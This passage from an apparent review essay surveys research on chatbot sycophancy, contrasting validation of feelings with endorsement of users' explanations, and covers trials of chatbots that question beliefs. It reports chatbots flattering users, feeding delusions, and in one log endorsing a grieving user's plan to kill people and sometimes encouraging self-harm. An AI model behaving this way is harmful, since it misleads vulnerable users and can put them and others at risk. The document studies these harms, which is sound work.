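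Chi and colleagues also adjusted for reply length, because longer replies have more room for every behaviour. With this adjustment, the gap in endorsement between friend and therapist grew from 0.31 to 0.43 standard deviations. The gap in reframing shrank but remained, and the difference in soothing was no longer reliable.

Posts that vented got more comfort (by 0.58 standard deviations) and more endorsement (by 0.31) than posts that asked for advice. Venting posts are more negative and more about conflict, but the difference in endorsement was still 0.23 after Chi and colleagues adjusted for this and for length and topic. The two kinds of post mostly came from different people, so other differences between the writers could explain what remained. The gap between the friend and therapist roles was also wider for venting. So a user who asks an assistant to be their friend and then complains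 about their boss is likely to get more agreement than one who asks the same assistant what to do about the boss.

The therapist version is not better for every user. If a manager really is retaliating against a user, a reply that reframes their account more and endorses it less is further from the truth. The therapist instruction contains no information about the user's situation, so it makes the model more sceptical of everybody, whether or not they are right.

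### What readers noticed

Chi and colleagues then asked 94 US adults to read some of the replies. Each person saw one post with its three replies, in random order, and did not know that a model had written the replies. They marked which of the nine behaviours each reply contained and rated its helpfulness from 0 to 4.

The average ratings were 2.73 for the replies without special instructions, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. Before the study, Chi and colleagues had decided to treat the friend and therapist as equally helpful if their ratings differed by less than half a point, which they did. Readers correctly guessed which instruction was behind a reply 48% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, mostly because they recognised the therapist's style.

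Readers were worse at spotting endorsement. They caught 18 of the 30 cases (60%) that both clinically trained raters had marked, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. They caught 67% of the reframing, which is not clearly better. They rarely saw endorsement where the trained raters agreed there was none, so their mistakes were mostly missed cases.

The two trained raters agreed with each other only moderately about endorsement (0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement). The readers' average scores agreed with the trained raters' average scores about equally well (0.41). The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because averages are steadier than single ratings, but they suggest that endorsement is hard for everyone to judge, including people with clinical training.

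The two judge models agreed with each other more, at 0.75, and with the experts' average at about 0.64. That is good enough to detect average differences across thousands of replies, but less reassuring if a company wants a judge model to decide whether one particular reply went too far. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that judge models may also share blind spots with the model they are judging.

### Training on what people like

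Companies often train assistants partly on people's ratings of their replies, which makes the assistants produce more of the kinds of replies that score well. If raters score replies that endorse a poorly supported explanation the same as replies that don't, training on those ratings won't discourage endorsement. The model could become more agreeable for some other reason, and the ratings wouldn't show it.

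This study doesn't show that ratings reward endorsement, because the friend's small lead in helpfulness was well within what chance could produce. The study is also a weak test of whether readers care about endorsement. Suppose readers disliked it so much that each additional standard deviation of endorsement lowered a reply's helpfulness rating by half a standard deviation. Across the full set of replies, the friend endorsed only about 0.31 standard deviations more than the therapist, so its helpfulness rating would drop by about 0.16 standard deviations. If helpfulness ratings had a standard deviation of about one point, that would be a sixth of a point, and Chi and colleagues would still have called the two equally helpful.

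The readers were also judging replies to a stranger's troubles. Someone who suspects their boss is to blame might rate a reply that agrees more generously than a bystander would. If so, training on users' own ratings would encourage agreement.

Chi and colleagues suggest that developers measure endorsement separately, and perhaps check each reply for strong agreement before sending it, adding some reframing where appropriate. The proposal depends heavily on the words "where appropriate", because a check that flags firm agreement about blame would also flag a reply that agrees with a woman whose husband hits her. If reframing were automatic, she would receive an alternative view of the violence because of a rule meant for people who are misreading their colleagues.

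Chi and colleagues scored only the first reply to each post, so an assistant that endorsed an explanation might still ask a good question two messages later. They measured nothing about the people who wrote the posts, and the experiment wasn't designed to test whether agreement makes users worse off.

### Scoring a good challenge

Counting endorsements can identify replies that agree too readily, but it can't identify good questions. Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionBench*, try to do that. They score chatbots on ten abilities, one of which they call *calibrated challenge*. It has four parts:

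- validating before challenging
- framing the challenge as an invitation
- using the user's own words
- avoiding sycophancy

These closely resemble the advice from Socratic questioning and motivational interviewing. An assistant would probably score well if it first validated the user's low mood and then said, "You said you're 'not cut out' for this. Would it be worth looking at what went wrong in March?"

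Each chatbot talks for 20 turns to a simulated user, a model Liu and colleagues trained on people's messages from real conversations. The simulated user has a hidden profile that determines what it will reveal and what will make it close up. In one example, a woman says she is terrified of getting married next year. Her hidden profile includes the belief that she will lose control of her life, and she will close up if the chatbot tells her that marriage is fine and she is overthinking it.

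She withdraws when a cheerful reply calls her nerves normal, but opens up when another reply describes marriage as "handing over your own say." The words "from where you're standing" attribute this view to her, so the reply engages closely with her explanation without declaring it true. Chi and colleagues' guide doesn't count repeating a user's interpretation in this way as endorsing it.

Liu and colleagues tested 28 chatbots in Chinese and English and found that many were poor at challenging users to an appropriate degree. Chatbots designed for role-play ranked near the bottom overall. The most frequent failure was warmth without substance, which fits the popularity of the templated replies.

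*Holding ambiguity*, another of the ten abilities, can conflict with challenging a user. It includes staying with a user's uncertainty without acting on it, and resisting the "righting reflex", a term from motivational interviewing for the urge to put people right. A chatbot that challenges the frightened bride may therefore earn marks for one ability and lose them for the other. Liu and colleagues include rules for when validation should take priority over challenge, but applying any such rule requires knowing which beliefs deserve a challenge.

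### Can a judge recognise a distorted belief from the text?

A judge can roughly assess all four parts of calibrated challenge from a transcript, including whether the assistant validated first, phrased its challenge as an invitation and kept the user's words. But an assistant could do all of this perfectly while challenging a belief that is true. For example, "I can see how much this hurts. You said he's 'controlling'. I wonder if he might also be worried about you?" is polite and warm, but it could be dangerous if he really is controlling.

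In CompanionBench, the judges see more of the profile that the designers created for each simulated user than the assistant does. The assistant sees only the user's age, gender and a summary of their history. Real users have no such profile. To decide whether "I'm not cut out for this kind of work" is distorted, a judge reading a real conversation would need to know about the user's performance reviews, deadlines and any layoffs at their workplace, which often go unmentioned.

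Some mistakes are visible in the text. If a user writes, "I missed two deadlines, so nobody will ever hire me," the conclusion goes far beyond the evidence, so an assistant can question it without knowing what happened at the firm. An assistant can recognize other mistakes from general knowledge. A father who writes calmly that his divorce caused his son's autism is wrong, and the assistant doesn't need to know anything about the family to tell him so.

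Chi and colleagues' data give a reason not to have the judge rely on extreme wording instead, even though cognitive therapists treat all-or-nothing thinking as a common distortion. The 14,040 people who had posted in both the venting and the advice communities used much more all-or-nothing language when they were venting, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. Someone who writes "I always ruin everything" on a bad evening may put it quite differently when asking for advice the next morning. A rule based on such words would often detect venting and give the judge little evidence of what the person believed.

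It would also be wrong about people whose situation really is extreme. "He never lets me see my friends" contains an absolute, but it may be literally true.

A benchmark could test for this by giving two simulated users the same opening message but different histories. One would have lost their job in a round of layoffs, and the other after three years of bad reviews. An assistant would score well only if it found out which user it was talking to before it challenged anything. It would get no credit just for asking questions that sounded equally thoughtful in both conversations.

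## What happens to people whose account an assistant confirms?

How often assistants endorse a user's explanation matters only if the endorsement affects the user. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly for quarrels, where the user's account usually makes somebody else look bad. The main experiments are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026).

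### Siding with people who were in the wrong

Cheng and colleagues first tested 11 models, listed in their 2025 preprint: GPT-5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and seven models with downloadable weights from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. The models judged 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were at fault. Other Reddit users had blamed the poster every time, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The models could give only a verdict, so the result doesn't show what they would have written to the poster.

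The models also replied to 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on some work. Among replies that explicitly took a side, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time on average. The typical model took a side on about 1,400 statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of the total. Many other replies may have simply helped with the plan, but the scoring method could not reliably distinguish helping from staying neutral.

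The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 US adults. In two of them, people imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that said they were either in the right or in the wrong. In the third, people chatted with GPT-4o for eight rounds about a real conflict of their own. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

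The table shows how much higher or lower people scored, on scales from 1 to 7, when the assistant took their side.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

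Repair meant apologising, doing something to improve matters, or changing one's own behaviour. People who imagined a dispute also wrote a message to the other person. Three quarters apologised or admitted fault if the assistant had disagreed with them, compared with half if it had agreed.

People liked the agreeable assistant better. In the live chat they trusted it 8 to 9% more and said they were 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. Some called it "objective" or "fair" when it was only repeating their own view. Telling people a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not weaken its effect on their judgement.

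A warm, friendly style had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This suggests that kind wording does not by itself make people surer of their case, which is encouraging for an assistant meant to validate users without endorsing their accounts.

### What the experiments compared

Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval and had no neutral condition. The gap in the table could therefore come from an agreeable assistant making people surer, or from a disapproving one making them doubt themselves.

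A later paper makes the second possibility look more likely. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 1,099 people that compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the sycophantic assistant did not blame the other person more and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. Cheng and Lee also co-wrote this paper, so the result does not come from a rival team. However, blaming the other person is a different measure from feeling in the right, and agreement might raise one without the other.

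Neutrality is also hard to achieve. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet agreement. This supports the worry that users also take sympathy as agreement when the assistant doesn't comment on their explanation.

The researchers chose the imagined disputes because the forum had blamed the poster, but nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts discussed in the 800 live conversations. Some participants may have been right to feel more sure of themselves and less inclined to apologise. If a user's partner has been hitting her, being less willing to "repair" the relationship could keep her safe.

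### Three weeks of agreement

People who confide in an assistant usually do so more than once. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 1,400 US adults for a three-week trial and analysed data from 1,364 of them. They randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. The suggested topics involved unwise behaviour towards other people, such as refusing to help someone, or towards oneself, such as neglecting sleep.

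At the end of the study, people with the sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. They spent just as much time with others. They were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the assistant as to close friends and family, and that gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group.

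Ibrahim and colleagues think the assistant raised the standard by which people judged their friends. In the neutral group, people rated how well the humans in their lives understood them 0.56 points higher than how well the assistant did. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in social satisfaction. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation made people expect that a friend, partner or relative would take slightly more effort to understand them. They also felt less need to talk the problem through further.

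These effects are small. A fifth of a point on a seven-point scale would be hard to notice in one person, and the researchers had registered social satisfaction only as an exploratory measure. People felt better after each sycophantic conversation than after a neutral one, but over the three weeks the trial found no difference in emotional well-being between people who used the different kinds of assistant.

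The study also cannot separate the effect of endorsing a user's account from the effect of validating the user's feelings. The researchers made the neutral assistant by having a second model strip validating and affirming language from its replies, so the sycophantic assistant offered both validation and endorsement while the neutral one offered neither. If people became less satisfied with their friends because the assistant was so understanding, an assistant that validated every feeling without endorsing any account might have the same effect.

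In a final experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and chose one to continue with; 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting users pick a style would not protect them from too much agreement, since most would pick the agreeable one.

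### Rehearsing problems with a friend

Dwelling on a problem for a long time in conversation could do some harm, even if nobody says anything false. In 2002 the psychologist Amanda Rose described *co-rumination*, in which two friends go over their problems and bad feelings again and again. She linked it both to closer friendships and to more depression and anxiety. The closeness rewards the friends for a habit that may be making them feel worse.

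Badawi and Ingram (2025), in *Co-rumination and depression*, say that co-rumination is well documented in depression. This doesn't establish which comes first, since unhappy friends have more to discuss. *Reconceptualizing co-rumination* (2026) argues that a trade-off between closeness and distress is too simple an account, and that the effects may depend on who is talking and in what circumstances.

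Nobody appears to have shown that people co-ruminate with chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues found something like its closeness, because people felt better understood by the sycophantic assistant as the weeks went on, but they did not find its distress. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) found some of the behaviour in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, which analysed 187,093 conversations from 766 people. People with at least moderate symptoms of depression talked to ChatGPT more about themselves, their relationships and their loneliness, often late at night. They may have been dwelling on their problems, or sensibly looking for help when their friends were asleep.

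Some evidence also suggests that venting to a chatbot can help. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey of research, describes an experiment in which young adults did this. Those who were fairly worked up at the time had a larger drop in negative feelings than a comparison group. This does not settle the matter, because someone could feel relief after one session and still be harmed by many.

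A chatbot could make the habit better or worse than a friend would. It has no troubles of its own to add, so half of the usual exchange is missing. But friends get tired or change the subject, while a chatbot will discuss the same dismissal every night for months. An assistant can keep this going without endorsing anything. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports an interview in which one user said that a chatbot's constant questions "really made me spiral worse", and that a conversation with a human therapist then resolved the problem. An assistant that asks questions rather than agreeing therefore needs to ask ones that help the user make progress, such as by leading to a fact the user can check.

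### When the explanation is a delusion

Delusions are the extreme case of a false explanation. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a user and a chatbot can amplify a false belief between them. The user voices a suspicion and the chatbot affirms it. The user returns with more conviction, and the chatbot's next reply builds on everything said so far. When Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 such conversations about a worrying event at work, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. But a language model played the user as well as the chatbot, so the simulation provides some evidence about how chatbots adapt to paranoia but very little about how people do.

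For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. Many of these people came from a support group. Another language model labelled 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking, often about having awakened a conscious AI or discovered new physics. Most of the chats in which the researchers could identify the model were with GPT-4o.

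One user blamed his grief on an AI company, which he believed had killed his AI girlfriend, and wrote that he would find a way to kill the people responsible. The chatbot accepted both his explanation and the plan he based on it. It suggested that he first try to bring her back and then, if he still wanted to "burn" those responsible, do it with her beside him.

The chatbot encouraged violence after a third of the 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts, and discouraged it after a sixth. (The paper gives 17% for encouragement in one place, but that seems to be the figure for discouragement.) It did better with 69 messages about suicide or self-harm. It acknowledged the user's pain after 66% of them and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56%, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 10%.

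Moore and colleagues also report signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, or more than 80% in another passage. Both figures should be read with care because they include messages that summarise what the user said to signal understanding, which counsellors do deliberately. These make up 36% of chatbot messages. More worryingly, 37.5% of chatbot messages attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas.

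### Who leads whom?

Those percentages cannot show whether the chatbots changed anyone's mind. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to find out with a statistical model of 390,447 messages, also from 19 people. The model assumes that each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and that this influence fades:

influence after t turns = β × e^(−λt)

Here β is the initial strength of the influence, measured in log-odds, and λ is how fast it fades, counting only the turns of whoever is being influenced. Before any fading, a β of 1.25 would raise the chance that a typical user in this sample writes a delusional message from about 5% to about 15%. The last column of the table applies the formula to a single message.

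| Influence | Initial strength (β) | Turns until it halves | Left after three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.56 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.42 |

A user's delusional message has a very large effect on the chatbot's next reply, but the effect soon disappears. Mehta and colleagues find that the chatbot's influence on the user lasts longer, though it still halves in less than one turn. Each side's tendency to stay consistent with itself persists. A chatbot that has endorsed a delusion tends to keep endorsing it, and each new reply influences the user again. A company might therefore do more good by getting a chatbot to drop an idea it has already accepted than by making it slightly less agreeable at the start.

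A version of the model in which chatbots had no influence on users fitted the data much worse. This means that a chatbot's delusional messages help to predict the user's later ones, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. This is evidence of influence, but not proof, because something outside the logs could produce the same pattern. For example, a user who has not slept for three days might steer the chatbot towards wilder ideas and also become more deluded for reasons unrelated to its replies. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that an experiment that deliberately varied a chatbot's behaviour with such people would be unethical.

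The sample is also limited to people who became deluded, many of whom joined a group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. Without logs from similar people who told a chatbot a strange idea and then let it go, nobody can tell how much a chatbot's agreement raises the risk of delusion.

### Clinical records and lawsuits

Psychiatric records avoid some of this selection. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". For 38 patients, the notes suggested that a chatbot had worsened their illness, most often by feeding delusions. For 32, the notes described seemingly constructive uses, such as understanding symptoms or easing loneliness. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so neither number measures how common these effects are. The researchers say their study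 does not document a direct causal relationship.

Individual cases have the same problem. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, treats the chatbot as one of several interacting factors rather than the main cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, concludes that the reports so far can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but cannot establish that they do.

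Some families and users have gone to court. Moore and colleagues mention seven lawsuits that two legal organisations filed against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to dependency, delusions and suicide. These are allegations, and evidence presented in court may support or undermine them. A court would also have to decide what caused a particular person's harm, which research on groups cannot establish.

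The theory is still plausible enough to act on. If a frightened user says that their neighbours are poisoning them, an assistant gains nothing by agreeing. That does not mean it should argue, because contradicting a delusion often fails, as Mehta and colleagues point out. It can take the user's fear seriously without confirming that the neighbours are poisoning them.

### People who say it helped

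Many users say talking to a chatbot has helped them. Vecchione and colleagues followed 18 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, some of them for months. Several had lost access to therapy or could not afford it. Participants valued being able to speak at any hour, finding words for what they felt, and not being judged. One felt judged by other people even when those people were not judging, but felt no shame with the chatbot. Another said that having somewhere to let things out made life "a lot less lonely".

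Most of this praise is for being heard, but the same people often disliked being agreed with. They called the chatbot a "yes-man" and complained of "glazing", their word for flattery, and many had written instructions telling it to stop. One wished it would "fight with me a little bit more". This fits the distinction between validation and endorsement well, though 18 volunteers cannot represent everyone. All used a chatbot at least weekly when they joined, so the study missed people who had tried one and given up, and perhaps those too attached to criticise it.

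For some people, being believed is itself helpful. A user whose family has always dismissed her account of a violent father may need somebody to accept that it happened, and sympathy that avoids saying whether it did could feel like another dismissal. Neither Cheng nor Ibrahim tested cases like this; they studied ordinary conflicts and doubtful decisions, where too much agreement is the obvious risk.

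The total benefit is unknown, as the psychiatrist Thomas Insel points out in *Chatbots are 'constantly validating everything' even when you're suicidal* (Gioino, 2026). He notes that most people who could benefit from mental health care are not getting any. A bad night that a chatbot made bearable usually leaves no record, unlike harm that ends in hospital.

### From quarrels to self-blame

The experiments on quarrels may not apply to a user who writes, "I lost my job because I'm not cut out for this kind of work." In a quarrel, agreeing with the user's account also flatters them, because it blames somebody else. Agreeing with this user means telling them that they are incompetent, so an assistant would have to contradict them to flatter them.

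Cheng and colleagues count it as sycophancy when an assistant contradicts a user's self-blame. In their example, a user says, "I think I did something wrong," and the assistant replies, "You did what's right for you." So their finding that models side with users does not imply that models confirm self-blame, and may imply that they dispute it. Training an assistant to find the user at fault more readily would help it handle quarrels better, but might also make it more likely to agree with people who already blame themselves too much.

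Mistaken confirmation also harms different people depending on the account. If an assistant wrongly tells a user that they were right to shout at their sister, the sister doesn't get the apology she is owed, but she can still call and give her side, which might change the user's mind. If it wrongly agrees that the user is unfit for their trade, the user is harmed, and nobody else knows there is anything to correct.

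Researchers do not seem to have run an experiment that measures what people believe and do after an assistant confirms their self-blame. Such an experiment would be hard to justify ethically. The closest evidence comes from Kemp and colleagues, who used a sham test to tell students they had a chemical imbalance. Within minutes, the result made the students more pessimistic about recovering. But the researchers supplied that explanation themselves, and it concerned serotonin rather than the students' own failings.

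The effect on trust is harder to predict. People in Cheng's experiments trusted the assistant that took their side, but that assistant also made them look good. A user who blames themselves might resent an assistant that agrees, and stop using it. But Marigold's work suggests that people with low self-esteem want others to see them as they see themselves. If so, the user might find the agreement honest and come back for more.

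## Can an assistant question an explanation and leave the person better off?

Questioning people doesn't necessarily help them, even if agreeing with them too readily does harm. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment, in which people who had been through a breakup had a single conversation with a chatbot designed to challenge their beliefs about it.

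### One conversation about a breakup

Menzel and colleagues recruited 254 adults in the US and UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They randomly assigned 121 to the chatbot, called overit, and 133 to a control group that only filled in surveys. Participants had gone through their breakups 18 months earlier on average, and almost a third were already in a new relationship.

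The conversation lasted about 20 minutes and had four stages. The chatbot first asked what had happened and how the person felt. It then looked for a "core limiting belief", such as "I was abandoned because I am not enough", and began going through the evidence for and against it. Next it asked "what if" questions and explored other explanations for events the person had interpreted negatively. Finally, it helped them put into words what they had realised. The belief about not being enough closely resembles "I'm not cut out for this kind of work", since in both cases the person blames a bad event on something lasting about themselves.

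The developers worried that the chatbot would be too agreeable to challenge the user's belief. A model told both to validate and to challenge tends to fall back on validating, and models follow instructions less reliably when a prompt contains many. The developers therefore separated the task of writing sympathetic replies from the task of checking whether the chatbot had challenged the belief. On each turn, one call to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reply, using only the instructions for the current stage. A separate call read the last three exchanges and recorded whether the conversation had reached five milestones, one of which was challenging the belief. The results fed into the instructions for the next reply.

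However, the check could delay the conversation only at the first milestone, identifying a belief. After that, the chatbot moved on mainly by counting turns, so a session could end without any real challenge.

Under the instructions, the chatbot also "MUST identify at least one core limiting belief". The published excerpts don't cover cases where the person's account is accurate and reasonable. A chatbot with these instructions would look for a limiting belief in the user who lost their job and had three years of poor reviews, and would probably treat a true belief as the limiting one.

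### What happened to their distress

Participants rated their distress on a questionnaire that runs from 16 to 64. The table gives the average scores.

| | Chatbot | Surveys only |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| After 7 days | 26.6 | 32.2 |
| After about a month | 26.0 | 29.0 |
| Average fall by 7 days | 9.2 | 3.7 |
| Average fall by about a month | 9.8 | 7.3 |

(The falls don't exactly match the differences between the scores above them, because some people skipped a survey.)

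Among people who answered at 7 days, distress fell by 0.70 standard deviations more in the chatbot group than in the control group, a large effect for one conversation. By the one-month survey, which Menzel and colleagues added later, the difference had shrunk to 0.26 standard deviations. The control group had partly caught up, and the chatbot group hadn't relapsed.

Menzel and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway. That would still be a benefit, but the explanation doesn't fit the data well. The control group's distress fell by 7.3 points in about five weeks, although the average breakup was a year and a half old. At that rate, the average person would reach the bottom of the scale in about three months, so most people who had been recovering steadily since their breakup should already have reached it. Some breakups were recent, but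 part of the fall in both groups probably has another cause, such as participants answering the same questions again or having signed up when they felt worse than usual.

About a third of participants didn't complete the 7-day survey (35% of the chatbot group and 31% of the control group). If the missing people in both groups improved as much as the average control participant, the chatbot's advantage drops from 5.6 points to about 3.6. If those missing from the chatbot group didn't improve at all, the advantage drops to about 2.4. So dropout could account for a good part of the effect, but not all of it under these assumptions.

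The control group is a bigger problem because it got no conversation. The chatbot group spent 20 minutes telling their story to something that responded sympathetically, which might have helped even if nobody had questioned a belief. In the trial that tested the components of cognitive processing therapy separately, people who only wrote about their trauma improved too. The chatbot group also saw their distress converted into a "breakup recovery score" out of 100, which may have influenced their later answers. Menzel and colleagues acknowledge these problems and recommend comparing overit with a chatbot that only offers support.

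### New explanations, true or not

Immediately after the session, 62% of the chatbot group reported a sudden insight, compared with 19% of the control group. People who reported an insight improved more, and statistically these reports accounted for about a third of the chatbot's effect. But people who felt better after the conversation might also have been more likely to say they had learned something.

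One participant's insight left them blaming themselves less, while another's left them blaming themselves more. The first had been "carrying the blame for my failed relationship" and now thought they had done their best and somebody they trusted had failed them. The second said the chatbot had connected their loneliness to "the wall that I had put up", and concluded that they were sabotaging themselves. Both may have been right, but the chatbot had never heard from either former partner, and nobody checked whether the new explanations were more accurate than the old ones.

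A third participant had thought they knew why they behaved as they did, but decided after the conversation that they hadn't known. Nisbett and Wilson would say this person had swapped one plausible theory for another. The trial measured distress, which a comforting but mistaken explanation could lower as much as a correct one.

### People who did not ask for it

Before the conversation began, everyone in the chatbot group had downloaded a research app, answered questions about their breakup and seen a recovery score, so the purpose of the conversation was obvious. Some still found the chatbot's directness uncomfortable, while others valued it.

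The job-loss user hasn't agreed to anything like this. They wrote two sentences to a general-purpose assistant, perhaps because they wanted to tell somebody. The same question that a breakup participant accepts as part of the exercise could make this user think the assistant doesn't believe them. We can't tell from the trial how many people would react this way, or whether they would end up worse off than if the assistant had only sympathised. The researchers also paid people to take part and planned the conversation around a change of mind, advantages that an ordinary chat doesn't have. A user who feels insulted can close the app after one message, when the assistant has challenged their belief but offered nothing to replace it.

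### Asking without supplying the answer

In earlier research, language models often wrote the new interpretation themselves. *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues showed models could help people spot "thinking traps" and offer reframed thoughts that suited the situation. It also describes work by Zhan and colleagues, in which clinical psychologists judged a model's reappraisals to be closer to established principles than those written by people. Their judgments show that the model can write a good reappraisal, but not what happens when an upset person receives one mid-conversation.

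Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead tested a chatbot that only asked questions. One hundred employees of a large US technology company each discussed a stressful situation at work with the chatbot, which was based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It asked 11 main questions and followed up when an answer was vague. The first seven covered what had happened and what the employee thought, felt and did about it. The last four invited the employee to come up with their own reappraisal of the situation.

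Some of these questions were still strongly leading. One asked how seeing the trigger "as a challenge rather than a threat" could change the person's response, and another asked for perspectives that would turn challenges into opportunities. Both assumed that a more positive view was available, so an employee whose manager was bullying them would have had to dispute the premise.

Immediately afterwards, the employees' stress about the situation had fallen from 3.38 to 3.09 on a five-point scale, but they didn't find it significantly less demanding or feel significantly better able to cope. The study had no control group or later survey, and its results exclude anyone who gave up halfway. Automated ratings of stress in people's messages also fell towards the end of the conversation, but this is weak support because the chatbot asked about troubles first and opportunities last.

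The employees' complaints are more informative. One objected that the chatbot assumed everyone involved was reasonable and wanted a solution, when another team had already shown it was neither reasonable nor interested in one. Another resented having to relive the situation for a bot after explaining it to colleagues. Some found the follow-up questions repetitive, and one said the conversation went on "much longer than I cared for".

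People disagreed most about how much the chatbot should challenge them. One wrote, "Lots of validation. It might have been better if it had challenged me." But another valued the validation because it confirmed that they had already thought of everything they could do. An assistant set to the average preference would probably have disappointed both.

One employee began by describing unsupportive colleagues and later wondered whether they were burnt out on the role. The employee may have discovered something real, or may have turned a legitimate complaint about their team into a problem with themselves. The study can't show which happened.

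### Motivational interviewing by chatbot

Other chatbots use motivational interviewing. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) tested one on 106 smokers. A week after one conversation, their confidence that they could quit had risen from 2.8 to 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Their readiness to quit went from 5.2 to 5.5, a change that was not statistically significant.

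This study had no control group either, and Ali and colleagues picked these smokers from a group of 159 mostly because their confidence was low, so some of the increase is probably regression to the mean.

In an automated assessment, 98% of the chatbot's utterances were consistent with motivational interviewing, compared with 92% in a set of good demonstrations by human counsellors. Yet the smokers gave it 42 out of 50 for empathy, while nurses in another study averaged 46. The chatbot did poorly on showing interest in the smokers as whole people. Following the method evidently isn't enough to make people feel that a counsellor cares about them.

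Getting that far took considerable work. The clinicians on the team reviewed early versions and found that the chatbot wrote too much, brought up smoking too soon and assumed how much people smoked. They also had to tell it not to start planning before the client was ready. A general-purpose assistant without such instructions may well make the same mistakes with someone who has just lost a job.

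*Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot* (He, Basar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the style itself matters by randomly assigning 229 smokers to a scripted chatbot that either used motivational interviewing or confronted them with the risks of smoking. Smokers rated the motivational interviewing chatbot better overall, mostly because they preferred the experience of talking to it. The study did not find that it did more to motivate quitting, and smokers in both groups said they felt more able and more inclined to quit. Similarly, problem drinkers in the 1993 trial argued more with confrontational counsellors but cut down just as much. In an earlier trial, a motivational interviewing chatbot did no better than a neutral one.

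Karve, Calpey and colleagues (2025), in *New Doc on the Block*, searched for studies published up to February 2025 and found 15. Only three were randomised trials, all of chatbots for smokers. Thirteen of the 15 studies reported that their systems were workable or that users liked them, but only three reported substantial changes in behaviour.

More recently, *Use of the Dynamic Systems Development Method to Inform Technology-Assisted Motivational Interviewing* reported interviews with nine smokers from a pilot trial. They liked the anonymity and regular reminders but disliked the misunderstandings and lack of rapport. In earlier design interviews, smokers had asked for a friendly, inquisitive chatbot that didn't lecture them. One complained that with chatbots in general, "I feel like I'm putting in as much work" as the bot. A user who has to tell an assistant three times that it has misunderstood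 their job loss might feel the same.

The designers of all these chatbots knew that quitting smoking was a good idea. A general-purpose assistant doesn't have the advantage of knowing the right answer in advance. The chatbots show that software can ask open questions and reflect people's answers back to them, but they aren't evidence that it can help someone examine an explanation that may be right.

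### Good at sympathy, worse at finding the belief

A chatbot can't question an explanation well unless it first works out what the person believes. In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues studied how skilfully a chatbot does this in cognitive behavioural therapy. They gave 65 young adults with mild to moderate distress one full session each and compared the chatbot's skill with results from 18 studies of human therapists.

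Dolan (2026) reports in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* that the participants were university students with problems such as perfectionism or anxiety about presentations. Each session lasted 30 minutes, and a second model tracked the time and signaled the chatbot when to move to the next phase. Trained graduate students rated the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which supervisors also use to assess human therapists. A score of 40 out of 66 counts as competent.

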